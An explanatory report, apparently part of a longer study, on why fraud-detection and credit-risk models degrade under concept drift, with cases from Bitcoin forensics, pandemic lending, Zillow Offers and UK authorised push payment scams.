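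From period 43 onwards, every model did badly. Weber and colleagues attribute this to the sudden closure of a dark market, an online marketplace for illegal goods, which they do not name. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, matched the records to the public Bitcoin ledger and found that they run from January 2016 to October 2017. That puts period 43 around mid-July 2017, which would fit the closure of AlphaBay, then the largest dark market, which went offline early that month.

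A single score for the whole test hides the collapse. In *Label-GCN* (2021), a random forest scored 0.811 over all 15 test periods but 0.030 from period 43 on. The overall score stayed high because most of the illicit transactions came before the closure, when the model still performed well.

More labels did not solve the problem quickly. Weber and colleagues retrained a random forest after every test period, generously assuming that all the true labels were available by then, but it still could not reliably find the new illicit transactions. At first it had few of them to learn from, and its training set was full of examples from before the closure. The best result after the closure in *Label-GCN* was 0.364. The network that achieved it received the true labels of all the other labelled transactions up to and including the current period, which an investigator would not have in time.

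### Testing the base-rate explanation

Maganti repeated the experiment in April 2026 with ten runs per model and stricter rules about what the networks could see in training. A random forest reached an F1 of 0.821, and the best graph network, GraphSAGE, reached 0.689. All the models again collapsed after period 42. Maganti attributes this to the fall in the base rate, from 11.6% in the training data to 0.3% in period 46, which left the models with the wrong threshold.

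If that were all, the odds correction described earlier would be enough. It rests on Bayes' theorem, by which the odds that a transaction is illicit are the product of two factors:

odds of illicit, given X = (base-rate odds) × P(X | illicit) / P(X | licit)

A pure base-rate change alters only the first factor, so each old estimate needs the same multiplier:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

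Here the multiplier is about 0.023, so a score of 50% becomes 2.2%, 90% becomes 17% and 99% becomes 69%. A firm that wants to flag only transactions that are more likely illicit than not would have to raise its threshold on the old scores from 50% to about 98%.

The correction requires a calibrated model, but the scores from one of Maganti's networks were off by an average of 28 percentage points. It also requires the new base rate, which a firm learns only from labels. The 0.3% rate is based on three illicit transactions. The 50% score should become less than 1% if the true rate was a third as high, and more than 6% if it was three times as high.

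However, a lower base rate alone does not change recall if the threshold is fixed, as it was in this test. In Maganti's figures for period 42, one of the graph networks had a recall of 36% and an F1 of 0.346, which implies a precision of 33% and false alarms on about 9% of licit transactions. The table compares this network's actual results with those it would have had if only the base rate had changed.

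| | Base rate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 42, measured | 11.1% | 36% | 33% | 0.35 |
| Period 43, if only the base rate had changed | 1.8% | 36% | 7% | 0.11 |
| Period 43, measured | 1.8% | 6% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Period 49, if only the base rate had changed | 11.8% | 36% | 35% | 0.35 |
| Period 49, measured | 11.8% | 4% | 2% | 0.03 |

The base rate accounts for much of the first drop in F1, because precision depends on it. But recall fell by more than four fifths at the same time. By period 49, illicit transactions were as common as in the training data, so the network should have recovered completely if the base rate were the only cause, but it caught 4% of them. Noise is not a plausible reason either, since that period had over a hundred illicit transactions by Maganti's count. The illicit transactions themselves must have changed, as one would expect if a large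 market closed and its users disappeared or moved elsewhere.

Two other results from the same paper support the same conclusion. The network's average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, fell from 0.483 before the closure to 0.031 after it. A model that ranks cases at random has an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, and about 3% of transactions were illicit after the closure. The network was therefore ranking transactions about as well as chance, so neither a new threshold nor the odds correction could have fixed it. The best threshold in hindsight also fell, from 0.72 to 0.40, whereas a lower base rate would normally call for a higher threshold.

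The figures for single periods seem to come from a weaker version of the network than the one that scored 0.689. But *EasyDGL* (2023) reports similar results for another design, EvolveGCN, which adjusts its weights from one period to the next. EvolveGCN's F1 on illicit transactions was 0.382 in periods 40 to 42, zero in the next four, and 0.037 in the last three, as the base rate rose again.

The market's closure does not fully explain the model's decline either, because Maganti's network had been missing a growing share of illicit transactions for months beforehand. Its recall fell from 83% in period 35 to 58% in period 38 and 36% in period 42, while the base rate in those three periods stayed between 11% and 15%.

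Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, defend a version of the base-rate view. They calculated loss by weighting a missed illicit transaction 10 or 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, and before each period they retrained a logistic regression on the previous ten periods. Thresholds chosen from past data often led to about twice the loss of the best threshold chosen with hindsight. They conclude that outdated thresholds did more harm than declining accuracy. Thresholds matter, and a firm can adjust them more easily than it can rebuild a model, but the comparison measures only the loss that a better threshold could have prevented. When a model can no longer tell illicit transactions from licit ones, even the best threshold leaves most of the loss in place, and the comparison does not count that remaining loss.

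### Test data in the training

Maganti's stricter rules were a response to leakage, where information from the test period gets into a model's training. A bank that trains a model today cannot use next month's payments, so a test that allows training on them does not measure how well the model will perform for the bank.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed the card number from their inputs to prevent a leak that is easy to overlook. A model given the number could learn to recognise a card that thieves had already used, and so score well on later frauds with the same card. In practice, the bank would have blocked the card after discovering the first fraud.

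Researchers often train graph networks on the whole graph, including the test period, and hide only the test labels. Maganti trained GraphSAGE this way and also on the training period alone, with everything else equal. It scored 0.294 when trained with all 49 periods in the graph and 0.689 with only the first 34. The leakage lowered the score here, although leakage usually raises it. In another experiment, leakage raised the score of a random forest that used the network's output together with the original features, from 0.699 to 0.807.

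No link in the Elliptic data crosses from one period to another, as Maganti's paper says, so its explanation that later data contaminated earlier data through links between training and test transactions cannot be right. Batch normalisation is a likelier cause. This step inside the network rescales its values using their average and spread across all the transactions being processed. If those include transactions from the test period, later data affects how the network handles earlier data. The stricter test also had a leak, because Maganti used the F1 score on the test period to decide when to stop training the networks. This would favour the networks, so it probably did not exaggerate the random forest's lead.

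The paper claims that GraphSAGE does better with random links than with real ones, but the experiment behind this claim seems to have used the leaky training set-up. GraphSAGE's F1 was 0.290 with the real links, 0.316 with none and 0.380 after Maganti shuffled the links. Maganti suggests that illicit transactions mostly have licit neighbours, so averaging over the neighbours makes them look licit. However, 0.290 is almost exactly the score from the leaky training and far below the 0.689 from the strict training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the value of real links to a properly trained network. In the strict tests, the network's output was slightly more useful with the links than without them.

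The random forest's win over graph networks is better supported but less new than Maganti suggests. Maganti describes a consensus that graph networks beat simpler models on this data, and lists the random forest of Weber and colleagues at 0.64. Weber and colleagues reported 0.788 for it, ahead of their graph networks, in a test that already kept later periods out of training and showed the results period by period.

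Even 0.821 is probably too high. Liang and colleagues report that Šafář and colleagues worked out how Elliptic had computed its features. Many of these features summarise everything the sending and receiving addresses did up to a date well after the test period, so the features of a 2016 transaction include information about what its addresses did in late 2017. Because every transaction of an address shares these values, a model can also recognise addresses from its training data.

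Liang and colleagues measured the drop in performance on Elliptic++, a related dataset that labels addresses instead of transactions. The usual test splits the addresses without regard to time, so a model is trained and tested on different addresses from the same periods. A random forest scored 0.846 on that test. When it was trained on addresses that first appeared in the first 34 periods and tested on later ones, it scored 0.257. Recomputing the features without future information raised the score to 0.291, about level with a logistic regression at 0.285. The base rate does not explain the drop, since illicit addresses made up 5.4% of the training data and 5.3% of the test data. Under the realistic test, the random forest found 23% of the illicit addresses, and about six in ten of its alerts were false.

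## 2020 to 2025: lending models in the pandemic and the inflation that followed

US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.7% in April, as state governments closed businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19. Lenders expected a surge in defaults, because unemployment and missed payments had usually risen and fallen together, but defaults did not surge. *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, 2023) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that the share of consumer loans at US commercial banks that were behind on payments fell from 2.46% in early 2020 to 1.69% a year later. Many of the lending models at banks were predicting losses that never happened, while the banks' trading models were recording VaR exceptions.

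In *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (2020), Cristian deRitis, who led model research at Moody's Analytics, traces the error to one input, the unemployment rate, which many models of mortgage and credit card losses relied on. Borrowers stop paying when their income stops. Before 2020, people who lost a job usually lost much of their income too, so unemployment was a good stand-in for lost income and easier to measure. Then the US government sent households stimulus cheques and raised unemployment benefits, so many incomes rose while jobs disappeared. Lenders also let borrowers postpone their instalments.

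During the pandemic, the same unemployment rate went with far fewer defaults than before, a change known as concept drift. The rate was also well outside the range in the training data, so the models were extrapolating a relationship that no longer held. Payment holidays also distorted the labels, because borrowers who would have missed a payment but had permission to skip it often did not count as late. As a result, the records of 2020 and 2021 make some borrowers look safer than they were.

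### Why adding subsidies did not repair the model

Dubinova, Lucas and Telg (2021), in *COVID-19, Credit Risk and Macro Fundamentals*, a study from the Tinbergen Institute in the Netherlands, tested the same kind of model on companies. They combined Standard & Poor's credit ratings from August 1995 to August 2020 with figures for US industrial production. In one common version of the model, estimated on data up to 2019, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a company with a weaker rating defaults in a given month are

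log-odds of default = −6.38 − 0.094 × (annual growth of industrial production, in %)

When annual growth in industrial production is 2%, the model's monthly probability of default is 0.14%. In April 2020 industrial production was 16.3% lower than a year before, which raises the probability to 0.78%, more than five times as high. Unlike missed payments on consumer loans, corporate defaults rose that spring, but the model substantially overestimated them. Dubinova and colleagues point to government support as an explanation, and to looser lending standards and renegotiated debts as possible ones.

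They prefer a model with a hidden factor that follows the defaults themselves. Each month the model compares the share of companies that defaulted with the share it predicted. If defaults were higher than predicted, the factor rises and so does the next prediction. This version followed the defaults of 2020 fairly well from month to month, but it adjusts only after an error, much as VaR rises only after a loss.

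The model did worse a year ahead. Defaults in April, June and July 2020 each exceeded a level that, according to the model run twelve months earlier, had a one in 10,000 chance of being exceeded. Defaults over a full twelve months stayed just below the equivalent level. Dubinova and colleagues consider that reasonably good, but the standard is lenient, because a model has probably underestimated the risk if defaults come that close to a level it rated so unlikely.

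Since government support seemed to explain the missing defaults, the researchers added it as an input, measured as the yearly change in subsidies relative to industrial production. With data up to 2019, the estimated effect of subsidies on the better-rated companies was −0.404. When they included 2020, it shrank to −0.012. Subsidies had varied so little before the pandemic that the first estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model multiplied that estimate by the largest subsidies in the sample and predicted that downgrades of the better-rated companies would become rarer, just as they became more common. It also predicted too few defaults among the others.

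Re-estimating the model with the 2020 data improved its default predictions, but a lender could do that only after the defaults had happened. The 2020 subsidies were so much larger than any before them that the new input did little more than mark the pandemic months. The model could therefore learn very little from it about how a smaller or differently designed rescue would affect defaults.

### What 26 banks reported

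The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports on a survey from August 2020. The Bank received 32 replies but left out the six from insurers, which were too few to represent their industry. The remaining 26 came from banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of these banks (about 35%) said that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. In a longer account, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*, Bank staff Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi (2021) add that two banks (8%) reported an improvement.

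The survey recorded what banks believed, and it graded effects only as small or large. The headline figure counts a bank with one slightly worse marketing model the same as a bank whose main credit model failed, and it combines credit models with those used against money laundering or in customer service. August 2020 was also too early to know how loans made that spring would turn out, so some of the other banks may have had problems they hadn't yet noticed.

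Bholat and colleagues write that traditional models also needed recalibrating, so the 35% does not show that machine learning coped worse than older methods. Half of the banks told them that the pandemic had made machine learning more important to their plans.

### Scores that kept working

LendingClub, a US online lender, used machine learning and data beyond the usual credit record to grade each loan from A, the safest, to G. Jagtiani and colleagues, who had all worked at Federal Reserve banks, asked whether these grades still predicted default during the pandemic. They studied more than 2.5 million loans made between 2014 and 2019, over a million of which were outstanding at some point between March 2020 and November 2021.

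Loans with worse grades still defaulted more often. Among loans made in 2018 and 2019, about 14% of those in the lowest grades defaulted, compared with at most 8.5% of those in the lowest band of the FICO score, the standard American credit score. This comparison favors the grades, because grades E to G made up less than 1% of LendingClub's loans in 2019, and a small group at the extreme end of a ranking usually has a higher default rate than a broad band. A fairer test is whether the grades add information to the FICO score. In the journal version of the study, Jagtiani and colleagues report that the two together predicted defaults better.

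They cite Di Maggio and colleagues, who had similar results with data from Upstart, another online lender. Applicants with low credit scores whom Upstart's model selected were unlikely to default. But they also cite Bao and Huang, who report that in China late payments on online lenders' loans tripled after the outbreak, while those on bank loans hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because the online loans had fixed instalments and the bank loans were credit lines, but one American lender's good results are still not evidence about the whole industry.

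The pandemic was also a less severe test of LendingClub's loan grades than one would expect from the unemployment figures. Conditions were strange, but most of its borrowers still had money. The company had started turning away its riskiest applicants in 2019, and at the end of 2020 it reported fewer late payments than its historical average.

*Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) tests more directly how quickly a credit score goes out of date. Joseph Breeden, who works for a modelling firm, used US mortgages from Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders. He trained a logistic regression on each of four two-year periods and tested each one on all four. A mortgage counted as a default when the borrower first fell 60 days behind. The table gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

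| Training period | Tested on 2016–17 | Tested on 2018–19 | Tested on 2020–21 | Tested on 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2018–19 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2020–21 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 2022–23 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

If you pick one loan that defaulted and one that did not at random, a model with a Gini of 0.60 gives the defaulted loan the higher predicted risk 80% of the time. With a Gini of 0.46, it does so 73% of the time. Ranking got worse in the pandemic, but retraining would hardly have helped. Even the model trained and tested on the same 2020 and 2021 data reached only 0.47, probably because job losses depended on things a mortgage application doesn't capture well, such as whether the borrower's employer could stay open.

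On loans from 2022 and 2023, both models trained before the pandemic beat the one trained during it, even though its data was newer. This supports Breeden's argument in the published version against the "common belief" that lenders must rebuild scores frequently to keep the ranking accurate. The evidence covers only one product and seven facts about each loan, and a fraud model is a different case when fraudsters are changing their methods.

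Breeden's other main result is less convincing. He splits the log-odds of default into three parts:

log-odds of default = F(age of the loan) + G(date it began) + H(calendar month)

H measures how good or bad conditions were for all borrowers in a given month. When Breeden fixed F and H in advance, leaving the regression to explain only the remaining differences between borrowers, the Gini for 2020 and 2021 jumped to 0.73 or more. He attributes the gain to better training, but it more likely comes from the test, which supplied the actual value of H for every month. The model trained on 2016 and 2017 gained just as much, and in those calm years H can have had little effect on what it learned. With the actual values of H, a model can assign higher risk to all loans in the months when many borrowers fell behind. This doesn't help a lender choosing between two applicants on the same day, because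 H is the same for both.

### The right order at the wrong level

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from comparing rank ordering with calibration. The LendingClub and mortgage studies mainly tested how well models ranked borrowers by risk, while the failed loss models were supposed to predict how many borrowers would default in total. Suppose a lender's loss model triples the predicted default rate for each of three groups of borrowers when unemployment jumps, but public support instead cuts all three actual rates by 30%, about as much as late payments fell at US banks.

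| Group | Normal default rate | Model's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 1% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Middle | 2% | 6% | 1.4% |
| Riskiest | 4% | 12% | 2.8% |

The order is right in every column, but the forecast is more than four times too high. The lender would still prefer the right applicants, although it would set aside far too much money and might stop lending.

Real changes are less uniform than those in the table. The mortgage rankings deteriorated in 2020 and 2021. A survey that Jagtiani and colleagues quote found that 13% of American adults lost a job or were furloughed in the first weeks of the pandemic. Only about half of these people said they were at least doing okay financially, compared with three quarters of other adults. When a shock affects people this unevenly, two borrowers with the same score can end up with very different risks.

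Breeden reports, without giving figures, that many lenders responded to the pandemic by replacing advanced scores with simple decision trees based on the credit bureaus' scores. Such a tree can serve as a fallback model, a simpler or older model approved in advance to take over when the main one fails. But if the main problem was the overall level of the estimates, changing how borrowers were ranked did little to solve it. Afterwards, most lenders either left out the data from 2020 and 2021 or included it unadjusted, and validators disagreed about which was right.

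### Overlays

Rebuilding a loss model, documenting it and having it validated takes months, and banks have to report their expected losses in the meantime. In 2020 many banks used overlays, which are adjustments that people make to a model's output when they believe the model is missing something. Credit-risk and finance staff usually propose the overlay, and a committee of senior managers approves it.

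Take the middle group above, with $1 billion of loans, and assume that the bank loses half of the money on each default.

expected loss = loans × probability of default × share lost

In a normal year the expected loss is $1 billion × 2% × 50%, or $10 million. With unemployment at 14.7%, the model's default probability is 6% and the expected loss is $30 million. The managers think public support will prevent 60% of the extra defaults. That lowers the probability to 3.6% and the expected loss to $18 million, so the overlay is minus $12 million. If they had assumed 40%, the expected loss would have been $22 million, and with 80%, $14 million. At the 1.4% default rate in the table, the actual loss is $7 million, lower than any of these estimates.

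The managers could not have determined from past data whether 40% or 80% was right. DeRitis writes that such adjustments for an unprecedented event are largely "educated guesses", informed by experience and by trying several scenarios. He describes two alternatives. A bank can change the input, for example by replacing the official unemployment rate with a lower "effective" rate that allows for benefit payments, or it can ignore the model's estimates for the strangest quarter and interpolate between the quarters on either side. Choosing an effective unemployment rate may be harder than choosing an overlay, and deRitis expects auditors to object more to altered inputs than to an open, well-documented overlay.

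An overlay can easily stay in place after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the bank expresses its adjustment as a 40% cut and keeps it after the support ends. The model's estimate returns to $10 million, so the bank sets aside $6 million, then loses $15 million if rising prices push the default rate to 3%. An overlay that raises the estimate can also become permanent, because managers can release the extra reserve in a bad year to improve reported profits. If developers retrain the model on pandemic data, its estimates may already include the effect the overlay was meant to correct for, so the bank counts it twice.

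A bank can limit these risks by recording each overlay's reason and expiry date, and by comparing both the adjusted and the unadjusted estimates with the losses that follow. It needs both comparisons to tell whether the managers' judgement improved on the model. British regulators have since included overlays in their expectations on model risk.

### Zillow buys too many houses

The home-buying business of the American property website Zillow shows what happens when a company trades on its own model's estimates, although Zillow was not a lender. Through Zillow Offers, it bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. It had to predict each house's sale price months ahead, and it learned whether the prediction was right only when the house sold.

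On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business. Zillow Group's *Form 8-K* (2021), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that day, reports a write-down of $304.4 million on homes bought in the third quarter for more than Zillow now expected to get for them after selling costs. Zillow expected another $240 million to $265 million in losses on homes it had already agreed to buy, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. It had bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so the write-down comes to roughly $31,000 for each home bought.

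According to the filing, the causes were unpredictable house prices and a shortage of capacity, made worse by the pandemic and by problems with labour and supplies. Zillow Group said in its press release that limits on renovation and resale had delayed many sales until the next quarter. These delays connect the two causes, because the longer a house waits for renovation, the further ahead its price must be forecast, at a time when forecasts are least reliable.

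Zillow Group's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". On a call with investors, the company described errors in both directions, as the return on its homes swung from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5% to 7%. The gain also came from an error, because prices had risen faster than Zillow forecast, but companies seldom slow down after errors that make money. Third-quarter revenue from Zillow Offers was more than six times that of a year earlier.

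### When customers choose the errors

*Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a University of Virginia teaching case, suggests adverse selection as another possible reason for the failure. Customers accept the offers in which the model errs in their favour and turn down the rest, so costly errors make up a larger share of a company's purchases than of its offers.

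According to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, the median error of Zillow's public home-value estimates was 2.65% for homes already listed for sale, which have an asking price to go by, and 7.26% for other homes. Suppose a company makes offers on 300 houses, each worth $400,000, using a model that values a third of them correctly, a third 7% too low and a third 7% too high. The owners know their houses and the neighbourhood, and more of them accept when the offer is high.

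| Offer | Houses | Owners who accept | Overpayment per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| $372,000 | 100 | 10 | −$28,000 |
| $400,000 | 100 | 30 | $0 |
| $428,000 | 100 | 80 | $28,000 |

The company overpays by an average of about $16,300, or 4%, on the 120 houses it buys, even though its average error across all 300 offers is zero. To detect the problem, it has to measure the error on accepted offers alone, which it can't do until it sells the houses. An unexpected rise in the share of owners who accept can be an earlier warning.

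Zillow does not mention adverse selection in its filings, and adverse selection cannot be the whole explanation. Alone, it would cause steady overpayment, but Zillow's results swung from a gain to a loss within months. A change in the whole market fits that pattern better. The two can also reinforce each other. When prices stop rising, local owners may notice before the change shows up in estimates from a model trained on past sales, and an offer based on last month's prices then looks unusually good to them.

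Lenders face the same problem. Suppose five lenders estimate an applicant's risk of default at 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, and the true risk is 5%. If each lender bases its interest rate on its estimate, the applicant takes the cheapest loan, from the lender that estimated 3%. The estimates are right on average, but the lender that makes the loan charges too little for it. More competition makes this worse, because the lowest of many estimates is likely to be further below the true risk than the lowest of a few.

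The economy can also change who applies. From 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. Breeden finds that mortgages made from 2022 to 2024, like those made from 2006 to 2008, were riskier than the age of the loans, general conditions and borrowers' credit scores would suggest. He attributes both episodes to sudden changes in interest rates, which alter the mix of applicants in ways that the usual data does not capture. When borrowing becomes expensive, for instance, people who can wait may put off buying a house, while those under pressure still apply.

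The mortgage data cannot fully separate this explanation from a simpler one, that inflation made life harder for everybody. A loan's age is today's date minus its start date, so the three parts of Breeden's formula overlap, and he has to assume that general conditions have no long-term trend. Recent loans also have the shortest records. Under either explanation, people with a given credit score default more often than they used to, so a lender whose model still ranks borrowers correctly may be charging all of them too little.

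## 2023 to 2026: generative AI, scams that customers authorise, and purchases by AI agents

In most of the fraud that card and payment models learned from in the 2010s, a criminal stole a card number or password and paid with it, often from an unfamiliar device. A model could catch much of this fraud by looking for signs that someone other than the customer was paying. Three developments have made those signs less reliable. More criminals now persuade customers to send the money themselves. Generative AI, which produces text, images, voices and video, can imitate the documents and faces that identity checks rely on. And some honest customers let AI agents, programs that can take actions such as making a payment, shop for them.

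| Input | What older data taught | Scam the customer authorises | Account opened with generated evidence | Purchase by an honest customer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device and location | An unfamiliar one suggests theft | The customer's own | No history to compare with | May be a server new to the account |
| Password, code or face check | Passing suggests the real customer | The customer passes | The imitation may pass | The agent may fail a check meant for people |
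| Payee | A wrong name suggests fraud | The name may match | The account may itself receive stolen money | An ordinary shop |
| Amount and history | A sudden jump suggests fraud | May start small and grow | Too new to have a pattern | Usually ordinary |
| Typing and browsing | Fast and uniform suggests a bot | Human | May look human | Fast and uniform |
| Kind of shift | | Concept drift | Concept drift | Change in the mix of inputs, and concept drift |
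| Typical error | | Missed fraud | Missed fraud | Honest customer blocked |

### The real customer on the usual device

Suppose 90% of honest payments come from the customer's usual device, but only 5% of thefts do. By Bayes' theorem, a familiar device then divides the odds of fraud by 18. If a payment's other features, such as a large amount and a new payee, give odds of 1 to 20, the model lowers them to 1 to 360, a probability of about 0.3%, and approves the payment. But victims of authorised scams use their own devices about as often as honest customers do. If the suspected fraud is such a scam, the odds should stay near 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%, which is about 17 times the model's estimate.

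British banks call these scams authorised push payment (APP) fraud. UK Finance, the industry body, compiles its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from its members' records. The report puts APP losses in 2025 at £576.4 million, 19% more than in 2024. Losses from unauthorised fraud, such as stolen cards and hijacked accounts, fell by 5% to £703.4 million. The next table gives averages calculated from UK Finance's totals.

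| Scam | Cases in 2025 | Payments per case | Average payment | Losses | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 14,893 | 3.8 | £3,900 | £221.5m | +40% |
| Purchase (goods never arrive) | 175,809 | 1.5 | £450 | £118.1m | +20% |
| Advance fee | 24,080 | 3.5 | £700 | £58.4m | +65% |
| Romance | 6,335 | 9.7 | £640 | £39.2m | +23% |
| Posing as police or bank | 6,016 | 3.2 | £2,900 | £55.5m | −18% |
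| False invoice | 2,305 | 1.6 | £11,100 | £41.3m | −4% |
| Posing as another organisation | 18,435 | 1.7 | £1,200 | £36.9m | −1% |
| Posing as the victim's chief executive | 197 | 1.3 | £22,000 | £5.6m | −53% |

In the first four scams, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, who turns out to be a criminal. In the other four, a criminal diverts money meant for somebody legitimate. Banks have better defences against diversion, including a check that the payee's name matches the account, and diversion's share of APP losses has fallen from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter. The name check does little against a fake investment firm that holds an account in its own name, and customers who trust the firm also tend to ignore warnings.

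A model that treats a payee as safer once the customer has paid it without complaint will rate each instalment of a romance scam as less risky than the last. Victims of romance and investment scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened. Until then, their payments are recorded as genuine, and a model retrained on them learns to approve similar payments.

Unauthorised fraud has changed in a similar way. Criminals increasingly trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, and the average loss from a fraudulent remote card purchase fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. A correct passcode or a modest amount is therefore weaker evidence that a purchase is genuine than it used to be.

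### Making both banks pay

Since October 2024, UK rules have required payment firms to reimburse most consumers who fall for APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The rules cover transfers between UK accounts over the two main same-day payment systems, and customers have 13 months to claim. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026) reviews the first year. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the main requirement, commissioned the review.

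The biggest change was that the receiving bank now bears half the cost. Suppose a £3,900 payment has a 2% chance of being a scam, so the expected loss is £78. If the banks refund the victim in full, each expects to pay £39. A sending bank that used to refund half of such losses already expected to pay £39, so its incentive to stop the payment has hardly changed. A sending bank that used to refund a tenth expected to pay £7.80, and a receiving bank often paid nothing. This matches Frontier Economics' finding that the new incentive was clearest for incoming payments and for firms that had seldom reimbursed their customers.

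A receiving bank can see how old the payee's account is, who else pays into it and how quickly the money leaves, though it cannot see the victim's device. The account may therefore look suspicious to the receiving bank even when the scam payment looks ordinary to the sending bank.

The PSR reports no evidence that guaranteed refunds made customers reckless, as some critics had predicted they would. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for insufficient caution, but this is weak evidence by itself because the rate also depends on how strictly firms apply the caution standard.

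### A refund decision is not quite a fraud label

Reimbursement gives victims a reason to report scams, so fewer scam payments should be mislabelled as genuine. However, only 24% of consumers in a survey that Frontier Economics cites had heard of the policy. Receiving banks also have more reason to link each claim to the account that took the money and to build up labelled examples of the accounts criminals use.

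According to the PSR (2026), consumers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, and firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. The label therefore usually arrives soon after a victim complains, and most of the delay comes before the complaint.

Firms treated about 301,500 of the claims as reimbursable. The remaining 136,800 are difficult to use as training data. Some involve disputes with honest traders over the quality of goods, and a fraud model should treat those payments as genuine. Others can be scams that fall outside the rules, such as payments to a cryptocurrency exchange or to another account in the victim's name. A bank that uses "reimbursable" as its fraud label would train its model to treat these scams as genuine payments. Some customers also falsely claim to be victims, which puts errors into the reimbursable group too.

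The PSR points out, in comparing its data with UK Finance's, that the definition of an APP scam changed when the rules took effect in October 2024. A bank that pools labels from before and after that date may therefore find concept drift in its data even where criminals' behaviour did not change. It can avoid this by recording what happened separately from whether it owed a refund.

### Why one report shows a rise and the other a fall

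Frontier Economics estimates that the monthly value of APP scams sent over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, was 21% lower in the policy's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. But UK Finance reports record losses for most types of scam in which victims pay the intended person. The figures differ partly because Frontier Economics counts a scam when it happens and UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the case, so a fake investment from 2023 can appear in UK Finance's total for 2025.

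Counting scams by the date they occurred is the better way to judge a policy, but it makes recent months look better than they were because some victims have not yet reported. Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, at least two years after the 2023 scams but only a few months after some of the 2025 ones. It acknowledges this difference in reporting time and draws no conclusion about long-running scams.

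Leaving out investment scams removes much of the delay from UK Finance's figures. Without them, APP losses were £352 million in 2023, £326 million in 2024 and £355 million in 2025, so they were flat rather than down by a fifth. These totals include payments that the policy does not cover, such as scam payments sent abroad, which rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025. Some criminals may have moved to payments outside the rules, as Frontier Economics suggests, but more than half of that increase had happened by the end of 2024, when the rules were less than three months old.

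The case for the policy rests mainly on what firms told Frontier Economics about their investments, and on the finding that fraud fell most at firms where it had been highest. The policy's incentives could explain that finding, but so could regression to the mean, since firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better afterwards. The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group to separate the two explanations. It seems likely that short-lived domestic scams did fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

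### Generated faces and documents

Criminals can now invent identities to open the accounts that receive scam money. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes (realistic media made with AI) since 2023. Many reports concerned altered or generated identity documents. Some criminals had used these to open accounts, then used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, including authorised scams.

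Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are fake, and its identity check stops 98% of the fakes, so 20 get through. If more convincing fakes reduce that rate to 80%, 200 get through, although the number of fake applications has not changed. This is concept drift, because an applicant who passes the check is now about ten times as likely to be fake. The error carries over to every later model that uses "identity verified" as an input.

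Fraud labels may be scarcer for accounts opened in the names of invented customers than for stolen cards, because there is no real cardholder to notice a strange payment and report it. The bank may learn that such an account is fraudulent only when a victim elsewhere reports where the money went, or when its staff re-examine the account.

FinCEN found that banks often detected generated documents when they re-examined them. Investigators searched for the same face online, compared the documents with each other and looked at the files' technical data. They also found fakes after noticing suspicious behaviour, such as similar activity across several accounts or withdrawals immediately after deposits. A convincing face does not change these signs, so a bank that keeps checking an account after opening it depends less on the first check. Live video checks also help, but criminals can generate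 video too, and stricter checks turn away some honest applicants.

### How much of the fraud involves AI

The best official count of AI-related fraud comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses in 2025, of which $893 million, or 4.3%, came from 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI.

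| | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9bn | $893m | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6bn | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0bn | $30m | 1.0% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money. The FBI thinks the investment figure is too low because many victims do not realise that AI was involved. Victims can rarely tell whether AI wrote a message. But the figure could also overstate criminals' use of AI, because somebody who lost money on a supposed AI trading program might mention AI even if a person ran the whole scam. The 4.3% reflects only what victims report, and even a correct count would not show how much of the loss would have occurred without AI.

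Other official sources give little information about the share. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026) calls fraud a key driver of banks' operational losses and warns that AI can facilitate it, but gives no amount for either. Banks flagged about $12.7 billion in suspected cryptocurrency investment scams over roughly two years from 2023, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026). That figure is the value of suspicious activity, not measured losses, and it isn't limited to scams that used AI.

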